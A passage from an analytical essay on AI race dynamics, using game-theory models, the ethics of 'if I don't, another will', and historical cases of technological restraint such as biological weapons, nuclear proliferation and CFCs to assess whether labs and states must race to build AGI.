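| **A races** | 2.6, −1 | −0.4, −0.4 |

Racing no longer dominates, because A now does best by matching B's choice. This is a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either may give up and chase a hare alone. The game has two stable outcomes, and both sides prefer the one without a race. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is at least 60 per cent likely to do so. If *C* rises above 16, A should hold back even when B races, because the added risk would outweigh the gain from racing.

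Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum arrive at a stag hunt in three steps. They cut the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of its dangers, and the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not gain lasting dominance. They then raise the payoff of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, since rivals that cooperate can make AI safer and war less likely. After the first two steps, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Only the third step makes holding back the better choice when the rival does the same. Their conclusion therefore depends on their judgement of how much cooperation would achieve.

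Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate where one game turns into another. In their model of two states competing for superintelligence, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. They measure the cost of a catastrophe in multiples of the value of a safe win. Two other quantities matter: the winner's advantage *W*, which is 1 if the loser gets nothing, and uncertainty about the technology *σ*, which is low if a small lead in capability decides the race. For equally capable rivals, their formulas give these thresholds:

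| Setting | Both race if the cost is below | Stag hunt if the cost is between | Both pause if the cost is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 and 8.9 | 8.9 |
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 2.2 | 2.2 |
| *W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 5.9 | 5.9 |

A government that considered extinction ten times as bad as a safe win is good would pause in all three settings, whatever its rival did. But this result depends on the 15 per cent figure, which Roussel and colleagues base loosely on surveys of researchers, and on the generous assumption that a pause removes the whole risk. When one state is well ahead, it may pause because it expects to win anyway, while the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

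### Which game are the rivals playing?

The answer depends partly on how large the winner's advantage is and how long it lasts, how likely a race is to end in catastrophe, and how far restraint would lower that risk. Leaders' beliefs about these things matter more than the truth, because leaders act on their beliefs. A government that dismisses loss of control as science fiction will behave as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma even if it is in a stag hunt.

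A state's willingness to sign a treaty would not show whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because players in both games prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state will cheat if it expects to get away with it, even when it is certain its rival is complying. That certainty removes the reason to cheat in a stag hunt, so inspections that reassure both sides are enough, without heavy penalties. A state that offers inspectors access to its own data centres is behaving as if it were in a stag hunt, where the main fear is being cheated.

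Some players' preferences may not fit either game. A lab or state that prefers a race to a halt observed by everyone will refuse even a treaty that inspectors could verify perfectly. Two of Amodei's three reasons for opposing a pause would hold even with such a treaty. Anthropic's reason for building is not that "someone else will build it" to the extent that those two reasons motivate him.

### Racing to the Precipice

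*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, where each team chooses how careful to be rather than whether to race. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. For example, a team with skill 1.2 and safety 0.4 scores 0.8 and beats a team with skill 1.5 and safety 0.9, which scores 0.6. The winning team's AI then has a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

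When *µ* is large, differences in skill mostly decide the race and cutting corners gains little, but when it is small, a reckless team can easily beat a more skilled one. The teams also have a level of enmity, *e*, which runs from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the equilibrium, where no team would gain by changing only its own safety level. If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each of the *n* teams chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, so safety falls with more teams or more enmity.

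Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when *µ* is 2 and enmity is at its maximum:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Surprisingly, knowledge of the teams' skill makes the race more dangerous. When everyone's skill is public, the leader has to worry only about the team in second place. It lowers its safety to the lead divided by *e*, the point at which that team would no longer gain by taking the extra risk needed to overtake it. A leader that is only 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster. Teams that can't tell how close the race is have less to gain from cutting safety further. Both patterns have exceptions. For example, if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal, adding teams reduces the danger,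 because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

The model is uncomfortable for labs because adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 0 to 33 per cent when nobody's skill is known. Altman's 2015 argument supported adding a team, whereas OpenAI would remove one if it kept the promise in its Charter. The labs are also closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top, since they release models that their rivals can test.

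The inspections needed in a stag hunt don't have to conflict with the result about knowledge. Inspectors could build trust by reporting whether a lab is keeping to an agreement, without revealing how capable its unreleased models are, which is the information that intensifies the race.

All teams in the model have the same preferences and differ only in skill, so none of them cares more about safety than its rivals do. The model also cannot represent a disaster that is worse than a hated rival's victory. Both omissions make the teams more reckless than some real labs might be, so the direction of the results is more reliable than the percentages.

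### The case for racing with China

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for racing between states in 2024. He argued that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that an authoritarian state could use it to make its rule permanent. He added that a country with a "healthy lead" could use part of it to work on safety at the critical moment. *Racing to the Precipice* supports that last point, since in its public-information case a bigger lead allows the leader to be safer.

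Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use an example to show how racing can be rational even for a state that takes the danger seriously. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which would end either in loss of control or in Chinese dominance. If the US government considers loss of control and Chinese dominance equally bad, it should build, since a 10 per cent risk is lower than a 20 per cent risk.

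This result depends on the assumption that the two outcomes are equally bad. If China would also have a 10 per cent chance of losing control, holding back becomes the better choice once a catastrophe is more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance. The 20 per cent figure could also change, because China's decision depends partly on what the United States does. An agreement that cut it below 10 per cent would make holding back the better choice even if both outcomes were equally bad.

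Katzke and Futerman's main objection is that the reasons for racing are also reasons to fear the race. If the first superintelligence would let its owner defeat any other state, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack its data centres first. The United States could avoid this danger if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, but then it would have nobody to race. It could try to keep the project secret, but data centres of that size are hard to hide. Its rivals might also hold back because they expected to win, but then the race would be close and the United States would no longer have a healthy lead. It would also lose its lead if spies stole the models, but preventing theft would give rivals more reason to attack.

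Katzke and Futerman add two further dangers. Gaining an advantage over every other military, including those of rivals only slightly behind, would probably require very fast progress, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. And whoever controlled such a system could dominate their own country as well as others. They conclude that states face a stag hunt. In their payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than about an 11 per cent chance that its rival will. In the stag hunt worked out above, the figure was 60 per cent, so states would need far better verification that their rivals were holding back.

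The danger of a preventive attack may be smaller than Katzke and Futerman suggest. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that both leading countries have nuclear weapons and that politicians may not take superintelligence seriously enough to risk a war over it. They still think war would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that being slightly ahead would let a country dominate its rival. If they are right, Katzke and Futerman's warning about war is weaker, but so is the reason for racing, because coming second would no longer be a catastrophe.

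Rendall and colleagues also ask how a US lead would make AI safer. Aschenbrenner's plan requires the US government to want to slow down once it is ahead, but the Trump administration has sought dominance and, in their view, shown little concern for alignment. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator in the United States.

An advocate of racing can fairly reply that restraint may not last. Katzke and Futerman hope an agreement could be verified because developing AGI requires enormous data centres, but they admit that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would make cheating easier. Rendall and colleagues expect that superintelligence will eventually be possible on widely available hardware. An agreement might therefore only buy time, though safety research could use that time. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting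 Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the United States better able to withstand rivals' AI-enabled military power, an approach that doesn't depend on who wins the race or how fast.

Even if the United States should race, it doesn't follow that any particular American lab should. The argument is about the United States' lead over China, and having several American labs compete with one another is a poor way to protect that lead. Their rivalry reduces the time for safety work, and each lab is another place from which China could steal a model. A lab in second or third place would have to show that its work adds to the national lead.

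### A careful lab's counterfactual impact

Armstrong and colleagues did not model a lab that is safer than its rivals, and Anthropic's case for existing depends on its being one. Such a lab could lower risk by leading in place of a more careless developer. But it also raises risk, because its own discoveries bring AGI closer and its success draws more investment into its rivals, which brings AGI closer still.

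Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent without the careful lab. If the lab enters, it has a 30 per cent chance of building AGI first, in which case the risk is 10 per cent. This lowers the overall risk by 0.3 × 10, or 3 percentage points. But the lab's own work brings AGI half a year closer, and the extra investment it prompts in its rivals brings AGI another year closer. If each lost year of safety research adds 1.5 points of risk, the lab's work adds 0.75 points and the investment in its rivals adds 1.5. The lab's entry then reduces the overall risk by 0.75 points, from 20 per cent to 19.25.

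The result is fragile. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Assumption | Gain from who leads | Cost of the lab's own speed | Cost of rivals' investment | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 points lower |
| The lab has a 20% chance of leading | 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.25 points higher |
| Its AGI is only 5 points safer | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 points higher |
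| A lost year adds 2.5 points of risk | 3 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 0.75 points higher |
| Half the rivals' extra investment would have come anyway | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 points lower |

The result changes sign when the lab's chance of leading falls below 22.5 per cent, when its safety advantage falls below 7.5 points, or when the harm from a lost year exceeds 2 points. Nobody can measure any of these quantities precisely. The safety advantage is especially doubtful because the lab itself usually estimates it, and if three labs each believe they are the most careful, at least two are wrong.

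The lab's influence on its rivals can matter as much as leading. If its example lowers the risk by 2 points in the 70 per cent of cases where a rival wins, the overall risk falls by another 1.4 points. If its presence instead makes rivals less careful and raises the risk in those cases by 2 points, the overall risk rises by 1.4 points and the lab does harm. Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree about the direction of this effect in their arguments for and against a "race to the top". This calculation leaves out the benefits of getting AGI sooner, which would also count in the lab's favour.

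The case for keeping a lab open can be stronger than the case for founding it was, because closing wouldn't undo the investment it has attracted, and many of its staff would go to rivals. But staying open doesn't require the lab to go as fast as it can. If a delay of a few months would barely reduce its chance of leading and would give everyone more time, the lab should slow down even by its own reasoning. If rivals are only weeks behind, though, the same delay could eliminate most of that chance.

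### When belief in inevitability makes itself true

In the earlier stag hunt, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 60 per cent likely to do the same. Suppose both states put that chance at 70 per cent, then lower it to 50 per cent because of speeches and essays about an unstoppable race. Both should now race, even though the technology and the payoffs have not changed. Each then sees the other racing and concludes that the lower estimate was right.

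Fisher and Severini suggest that AGI may become inevitable because people believe it is. This could not happen in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where both sides race whatever they expect of each other, so the suggestion makes sense only if restraint was a real possibility to begin with. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it was. They argued in 2025 that the world was not yet in a race to AGI, and that an American decision to race could start one by convincing China it had no other option. Rendall and colleagues were still giving the same warning about race talk in October 2026.

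Something similar can happen between companies. A founder who persuades investors that AGI is certain and close raises money for his own lab, but the same investors may also fund its rivals. Those rivals then become part of the evidence that someone else will build AGI.

Beliefs can also shift towards restraint. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments have come to see losing control of AI as a greater danger, and cite the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the AI safety institutes that followed. Most of the government action they describe dates from 2023 and 2024, before the Trump administration made dominance its goal, so the trend may have reversed in the US government. A better way to change a rival's expectations is to offer to hold back if it does too. Katzke and Futerman point out that a credible offer of this kind is enough in a stag hunt, because the rival then does best by accepting.

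### "If I don't, another will"

"Someone else will build it" can mean that building it makes no difference, so nobody can blame the builder, or that building it makes things better, because whoever took the builder's place would do it worse. The labs mostly mean the second. Philosophers have tested both arguments, often with cases similar to the labs'.

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but could take a job in a laboratory that develops them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more zealously. If only results count, George should take the job. Williams thought this conclusion was reached far too quickly, because George has a special responsibility for his own actions that he doesn't have for other people's, and the job would require him to act against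 his deepest commitments.

Even if George should accept the job, his case differs from a careful lab's. He does good by working slowly, but a careful lab has to keep up with its rivals to have the influence it wants. George also fills a post that already exists. A lab's founder creates new posts, so the rival team he fears keeps working while his own joins the race. Google, for example, kept its AI laboratories open after OpenAI was founded in 2015.

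A lab's claim that its work makes no difference is weaker. Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) describes a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people each have a hundred beans for lunch. If each bandit takes one bean from every villager, no bandit makes a noticeable difference to anyone, but the villagers all go hungry. A lab that releases a model only slightly better than those already available is in much the same position as one bandit.

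Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) deals with the harder case, in which one person's act changes nothing. Two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each gunman can correctly say that the man would have died anyway, but if that were an excuse, neither would have done wrong. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. By the same reasoning, if several labs would each build a dangerous AGI without the others, none is excused by the fact that its own withdrawal would change nothing.

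William MacAskill defended a more permissive view in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014). He argued that someone may take a morally controversial job to give away much of the salary, partly because another person would otherwise do the same work. A lab could similarly argue that the harm would happen without it but the safety research would not. But this argument holds only if the harm would be nearly the same with or without the lab. A lab that speeds up the whole field adds harm, and the calculation above shows how easily that can outweigh its good influence.

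Someone who cares only about results should therefore support a careful lab if the calculation favours it, however narrowly. Someone who also thinks it wrong to endanger people without their consent may still accept doing so to avert a much greater danger, but will want a large benefit and good evidence for it. A 0.75-point reduction in risk, which becomes an increase if the lab is slightly less careful than it believes, does not meet that standard. If a lab builds only because others would, it should also support enforceable limits on all labs, including itself, since such limits would remove its reason for building.

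## Historical cases: technologies stopped, delayed or invented more than once

Enforceable limits on every lab would achieve little if societies can't hold back a valuable technology. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue from history that they can't. They compare humanity to a stream that barriers can slow but not keep from reaching the valley floor. The three founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate every job, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply.

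### The evidence from independent invention

Different people often invent the same thing at about the same time, which suggests that inventions seldom depend on one gifted person. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process that now produces the world's aluminium. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office. *Two Paths to the Telephone* (Hounshell, 1980) reports that Gray sketched his device three days before that date and Bell sketched his 24 days after it. Some historians suspect that Bell had learned of Gray's design by then, so the two inventions may not have been fully independent.

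*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person made independently. According to Kevin Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable*, the two sociologists searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for the years 1420 to 1901 and found five men with a claim to be the sole inventor of the steamboat. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place.

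Such lists show that multiple invention happens but not how often, because their compilers went looking for examples. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gathers attempts to measure the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said somebody had already beaten them to the result of their current project, which implies about 2.5 per cent over a whole project. In structural biology, more than one team was working on the same or a closely related protein in 2.9 per cent of cases. If somebody else had a 3 per cent chance each year of making any given discovery, 54 per cent of discoveries (0.97 to the power of 20) would still have no second discoverer after 20 years.

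Important discoveries are more likely to be made by someone else if the first discoverer fails, because more people look for them. If the chance that someone succeeds is 10 per cent a year, the chance that nobody succeeds within 20 years is 12 per cent. Clancy concludes that the central parts of human knowledge are robust, but the minor ones are not. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) supports this conclusion. It examines about 190 historically significant inventions from 1800 to 1970 and finds that more than one person or group worked on 105 of them. In 72 cases, or 38 per cent, more than one effort succeeded or came close. The share that somebody else would eventually have invented is probably higher, since people tend to stop working on an invention once somebody else has it.

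Other scholars make stronger claims on weaker grounds. Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, writes that almost all significant technologies had two or more inventors at nearly the same time, but Potter's count does not support this. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million papers and found that breakthroughs tend to be multiple. But they treat papers as the same discovery if the papers independently displace the same older reference, and two quite different ideas could do that. Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert Merton's remark that discoveries made only once need a special explanation. In the longer passage in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton is stating a hypothesis, that all discoveries are "in principle" multiples. This is very hard to test, because anyone can claim that a discovery made only once would otherwise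 have been made later by someone else.

Barnett and colleagues also point to societies that developed apart. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a professional army, as Spain did, even though their peoples had been separated for more than 10,000 years. This is good evidence that farming societies with large populations tend to find similar solutions. But the list leaves out large differences, such as the iron, ocean-going ships and guns that Spain had and the Aztecs lacked. Some of the similarities also come from borrowing. Spain's zero, for example, came from India through the Arab world.

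People recognise AGI's importance in advance, so Clancy's findings suggest that others would probably still develop it if any one researcher or lab stopped, provided that it is feasible and nobody restricts it.

### What convergence leaves open

All this evidence comes from cases where nobody was trying to stop the invention. No government wanted to prevent aluminium smelting, for example. Héroult's success shows that stopping Hall alone would not have prevented the invention, but it doesn't show that France and the United States would have failed if they had worked together to stop both men.

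Convergence is also weak evidence about timing. Barnett and colleagues argue that technologies appear soon after they become possible, and estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it. Penicillin took much longer. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Clancy writes that the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when the Cold War ended and he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done much of the relevant work.

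The same invention can also have different uses. Ancient Mexicans made small clay animals with wheels but no carts, probably because they had no large animals to pull them. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, accepts that technology shapes society a great deal but argues that how a society reaches an outcome still matters. In Keller's view, Britain was bound to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia became independent gradually and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, argues that people can choose which technologies to advance first, such as protective ones before dangerous ones. Kulveit argues that humanity has been getting better at coordinating, so its past failures may not predict future ones.

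Barnett and colleagues concede that delaying a technology or regulating its use may be possible. To justify speeding up AI, they therefore also need to claim that it will be beneficial. They promise medical cures, longer lives and less pain, but Keller complains that they barely argue for the claim.

They also answer some obvious counterexamples, arguing that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas did the same job, and could forgo human cloning because its advantages would take decades to appear. They therefore end up defending a narrower claim, that efforts to prevent a technology fail if it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. This is more plausible than the metaphor of the stream and the valley, but it risks becoming true by definition if every technology that people restrain is judged afterwards not to have been advantageous enough.

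### The case for restraint

Sam Altman told the New York Times in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", deliberately echoing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. The journalist Garrison Lovely quotes and rejects this line in Obsolete. He argues that technology results from choices, which people have shaped before and can shape again.

Grace makes the fullest version of this argument. She observes that the world pursues very few of the technologies it could, and lists about ten areas where she thinks concern about safety or ethics has drastically slowed economically valuable technologies. They include fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and much medical research. One of her examples is a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of such vaccines from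 the 1970s to the 2000s. The ban shows that restraint can last for decades even when lives depend on the technology, and that it can be a mistake.

Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, makes a similar case in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). He examines strategically promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, although many at the time thought them inevitable. Maas has collected about 160 candidates but warns that many need much more analysis. This caution is needed because a technology can fail for reasons other than restraint, and the cases below differ a good deal in how much restraint mattered.

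### Cloned and gene-edited people

In 1997 researchers in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then banned the cloning of human babies. The United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against it in 2005, but the United States has never passed a federal ban. Almost 30 years after Dolly, nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human. The technique still spread to other animals. Companies clone pets, horses and cattle, and in 2018 Chinese scientists announced that they had cloned monkeys.

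Society has lost very little by forgoing human cloning. Few would-be parents need it, and the technique had an alarming failure rate. The Scottish team made 277 reconstructed eggs to get one lamb. Barnett and colleagues are right that a single generation of restraint is weak evidence about technologies with large and immediate benefits. But Grace notes that countries have also held back, without any explicit agreement, from genetically altering their citizens, which she thinks would make them more competitive.

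He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, broke that norm. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. Chinese guidelines already forbade this but carried no clear penalty. Scientists around the world condemned him, a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and China then made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. The norm failed to prevent the first attempt but seems to have deterred imitators. Pressure on it is growing, though. In 2025 a startup called Preventive raised $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

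He Jiankui needed only a small team and ordinary laboratory equipment to edit human embryos, and the three children born with edited genes do not endanger anyone else. A ban on such editing can still count as a success despite violations like this. If one unaligned AGI could cause a catastrophe, a ban on AGI would have to prevent violations more reliably.

### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons in 1969, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling them, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Most states have joined it. Sharpe, in *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, attributes the ban to moral horror, fear that the weapons would spread and Nixon's decision. He adds that the choice was relatively easy, since nobody stood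 to make money from the weapons and the major powers had more effective ones.

The treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it from the beginning. Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business, helped run a programme that employed tens of thousands of people and turned anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

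The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most worrying precedent for an agreement on AGI. The Soviet Union signed a ban, then ran a huge secret programme for most of two decades, which it could hide partly because equipment for making vaccines looks much like equipment for making weapons. The Americans lost little by complying because they could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. A state that honoured an AGI ban while its rival cheated might have no comparable deterrent. The treaty still did some good. It made the weapons shameful enough for the Soviet Union to hide them, and most countries that could have built them apparently did not.

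### The German bomb and the spread of nuclear weapons

Barnett and colleagues regard nuclear weapons as the true test of restraint, because nothing else can substitute for them. The United States built the first ones in a race against Germany, which was making little effort to build its own.

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, feared that Germany would use it to make a bomb. In August 1939 he helped write a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed. Physicists in Britain, driven by similar fears, worked out that a bomb was practical, and their findings helped persuade the Americans to build one. The resulting Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people.

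Germany had a uranium project, with Werner Heisenberg among its leading scientists. But by 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and handed the research back to civilian institutes. The German scientists never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. In November 1944, an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg that showed how far behind the Germans were. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the Manhattan Project once he learned that the Germans had given up. Nearly everyone else stayed, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, after Germany surrendered.

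The decision to start the Manhattan Project was reasonable, because nobody in 1939 could rule out a German bomb and a Nazi monopoly would have been terrible. Continuing after 1944 needed a different justification. By then the work went on partly because it was already under way, and partly for new purposes, such as ending the war with Japan and gaining an advantage over the Soviet Union. A lab that builds AGI because of a rival should therefore say in advance what it would do if the rival turned out to be far behind.

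The race also helped create the competitor it was meant to forestall. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project passed on its designs, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was close to a copy of an American one. Szilárd had persuaded colleagues to withhold findings that might help Germany, and Grace cites this as a model for slowing dangerous research. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the silence suggested a secret bomb project.

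Several countries looked into building an atomic bomb during the Second World War, so one of them would probably have built it eventually, as an advocate of inevitability could argue. But only the United States spent enough to finish by 1945, and it did so partly because of a mistaken belief about Germany.

Once the bomb existed, governments did far better at limiting its spread than many had expected. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do, although dozens have had the industry and expertise to build them. Under a treaty that took effect in 1970, most countries promised not to acquire the weapons and accepted inspections. Alliances reduced the need for them, and the United States pressed allies such as South Korea and Taiwan to drop their programmes. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The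 system did not stop India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, or North Korea, which left it and tested a bomb in 2006.

This record counts against the claim that states always build a weapon that offers overwhelming advantages, since most states that could have built nuclear weapons chose not to. But many of them relied on the protection of a nuclear-armed state, and no ban has led the leading powers to disarm. Non-proliferation is a precedent for limiting AGI to a few builders, but it is weaker evidence that those few would all choose not to build it.

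Sharpe describes two narrower agreements between the nuclear powers. The 1963 test ban reduced radioactive fallout, but testing continued underground. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty kept nuclear weapons out of orbit, even though they might have been useful there. It worked partly because each side could detect the other's weapons fairly easily.

### Nuclear power and supersonic airliners

American utilities cancelled more than a hundred planned nuclear reactors, most of them in the 1970s and 1980s. Public fear and stricter safety rules contributed, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but many cancellations came earlier, as building costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. In Germany, the government made a deliberate decision to phase out nuclear power, and the last three reactors closed in April 2023. France still gets most of its electricity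 from reactors, and China is building many new ones.

The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that Germany's nuclear phase-out was causing about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mainly because coal plants replaced some of the lost power and polluted the air. Substitutes made nuclear power easier to give up, as Barnett and colleagues rightly say, but governments accepted them even though they were worse in ways that killed people. So a society can refuse a technology that is useful, and even one that is better than its substitutes.

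Supersonic airliners are a weaker example. In 1971, after protests about noise and the environment, the US Congress stopped paying for Boeing to develop one. Two years later, regulators banned civil aircraft from breaking the sound barrier over American land. Britain and France built Concorde anyway, but only 14 flew for airlines, and the last retired in 2003. The main loss to the public was faster travel for people who could afford the fares.

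Concorde burned so much fuel that it might have failed even without the US ban on supersonic flight over land, though the ban also removed some of its best routes. In many cases cited as examples of restraint, politics and economics likewise pushed in the same direction, and nobody can say which was decisive. The decision to ban these flights was not permanent either. In June 2025, President Donald Trump ordered regulators to repeal the ban, after a startup's test aircraft had flown faster than sound.

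### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and in 1985 British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica. In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which set a timetable for cutting production. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

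The treaty was well designed. It restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside, so they had little to gain by refusing to join. Rich countries paid poorer ones more than $4 billion to switch, and governments could tighten the limits as the science improved. The world has phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals the treaty originally set out to control, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

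Some producers broke the ban, and smugglers traded CFCs in the 1990s. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of the banned gases had been rising for several years. The gas can be detected in the air outside the country that emits it, so scientists could use measurements in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities cracked down.

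This is the best evidence that all the world's governments can end a profitable technology. But it helped greatly that chemical companies could develop and profit from substitutes, and that a little cheating did little harm. Narrow AI might substitute for AGI if it can deliver enough of the benefits.

### Which cases are missing

A technology that nobody built seldom has a museum or a company history, and the people who decided against it may have left no record. Maas argued in Verfassungsblog that this makes people underestimate how common restraint is. But a list of restraint can also overstate it, because anyone looking for cases may include ideas that were just too expensive. The same kind of search can bias Ogburn and Thomas's list, since they set out to find inventions with several inventors.

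Successful cheating is hidden too. Without the defectors, historians might now describe the Biological Weapons Convention as a nearly complete success during the Cold War. What is called restraint is also sometimes only a delay. Biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, agreed on safety rules at the Asilomar conference in California the next year, and then went ahead. Sharpe counts this as a success because the field developed more safely, but it is a precedent for slowing research, not for banning it permanently.

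For these reasons, the share of past technologies that people restrained cannot be used to estimate how likely they are to restrain AGI. Nobody knows how many technologies people could have restrained, and most of them did not resemble AGI. A few well-documented cases are more useful, because they show which conditions made restraint work.

### How AGI differs

| | What did giving it up cost? | Could outsiders detect cheating? | Who could build it? |
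|---|---|---|---|
| **Human cloning** | Very little | Only if a birth became known | Many laboratories |
| **Biological weapons** | Little, for states with nuclear weapons | Poorly | Many states |
| **Nuclear weapons** | Great military power | Fairly well, from fuel plants and tests | Dozens of states |
| **CFCs** | Some money, until substitutes were ready | Well, from gases in the air | Many chemical companies |
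| **AGI** | Perhaps enormous wealth and power | Partly, from large data centres | A few companies at present |

AGI differs from these cases most obviously in its commercial value. Sharpe notes that companies and investors were already putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI in 2025, whereas nobody profited much from biological weapons or nuclear tests. Among these cases, CFCs come closest to a product that large industries wanted to keep, and those industries had alternatives. Grace makes the good counterpoint that a machine likely to destroy its owner is worthless to them, however profitable it seems. But this argument can only deter the people in charge if they believe in the danger. Measurements of the ozone hole settled much of the argument over the danger of CFCs, while the people building AGI still disagree about its risk.

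Cheating would be harder to detect than with CFCs but perhaps easier than with biological weapons. AGI requires data centres that are hard to hide and specialised chips from a small number of suppliers. But an inspector who finds a data centre still has to learn what its computers are doing, because the same chips can train a forbidden system or run a permitted one. Sharpe also warns that many of the successful agreements date from 1963 to 1975, when relations between the superpowers may have been unusually favourable.

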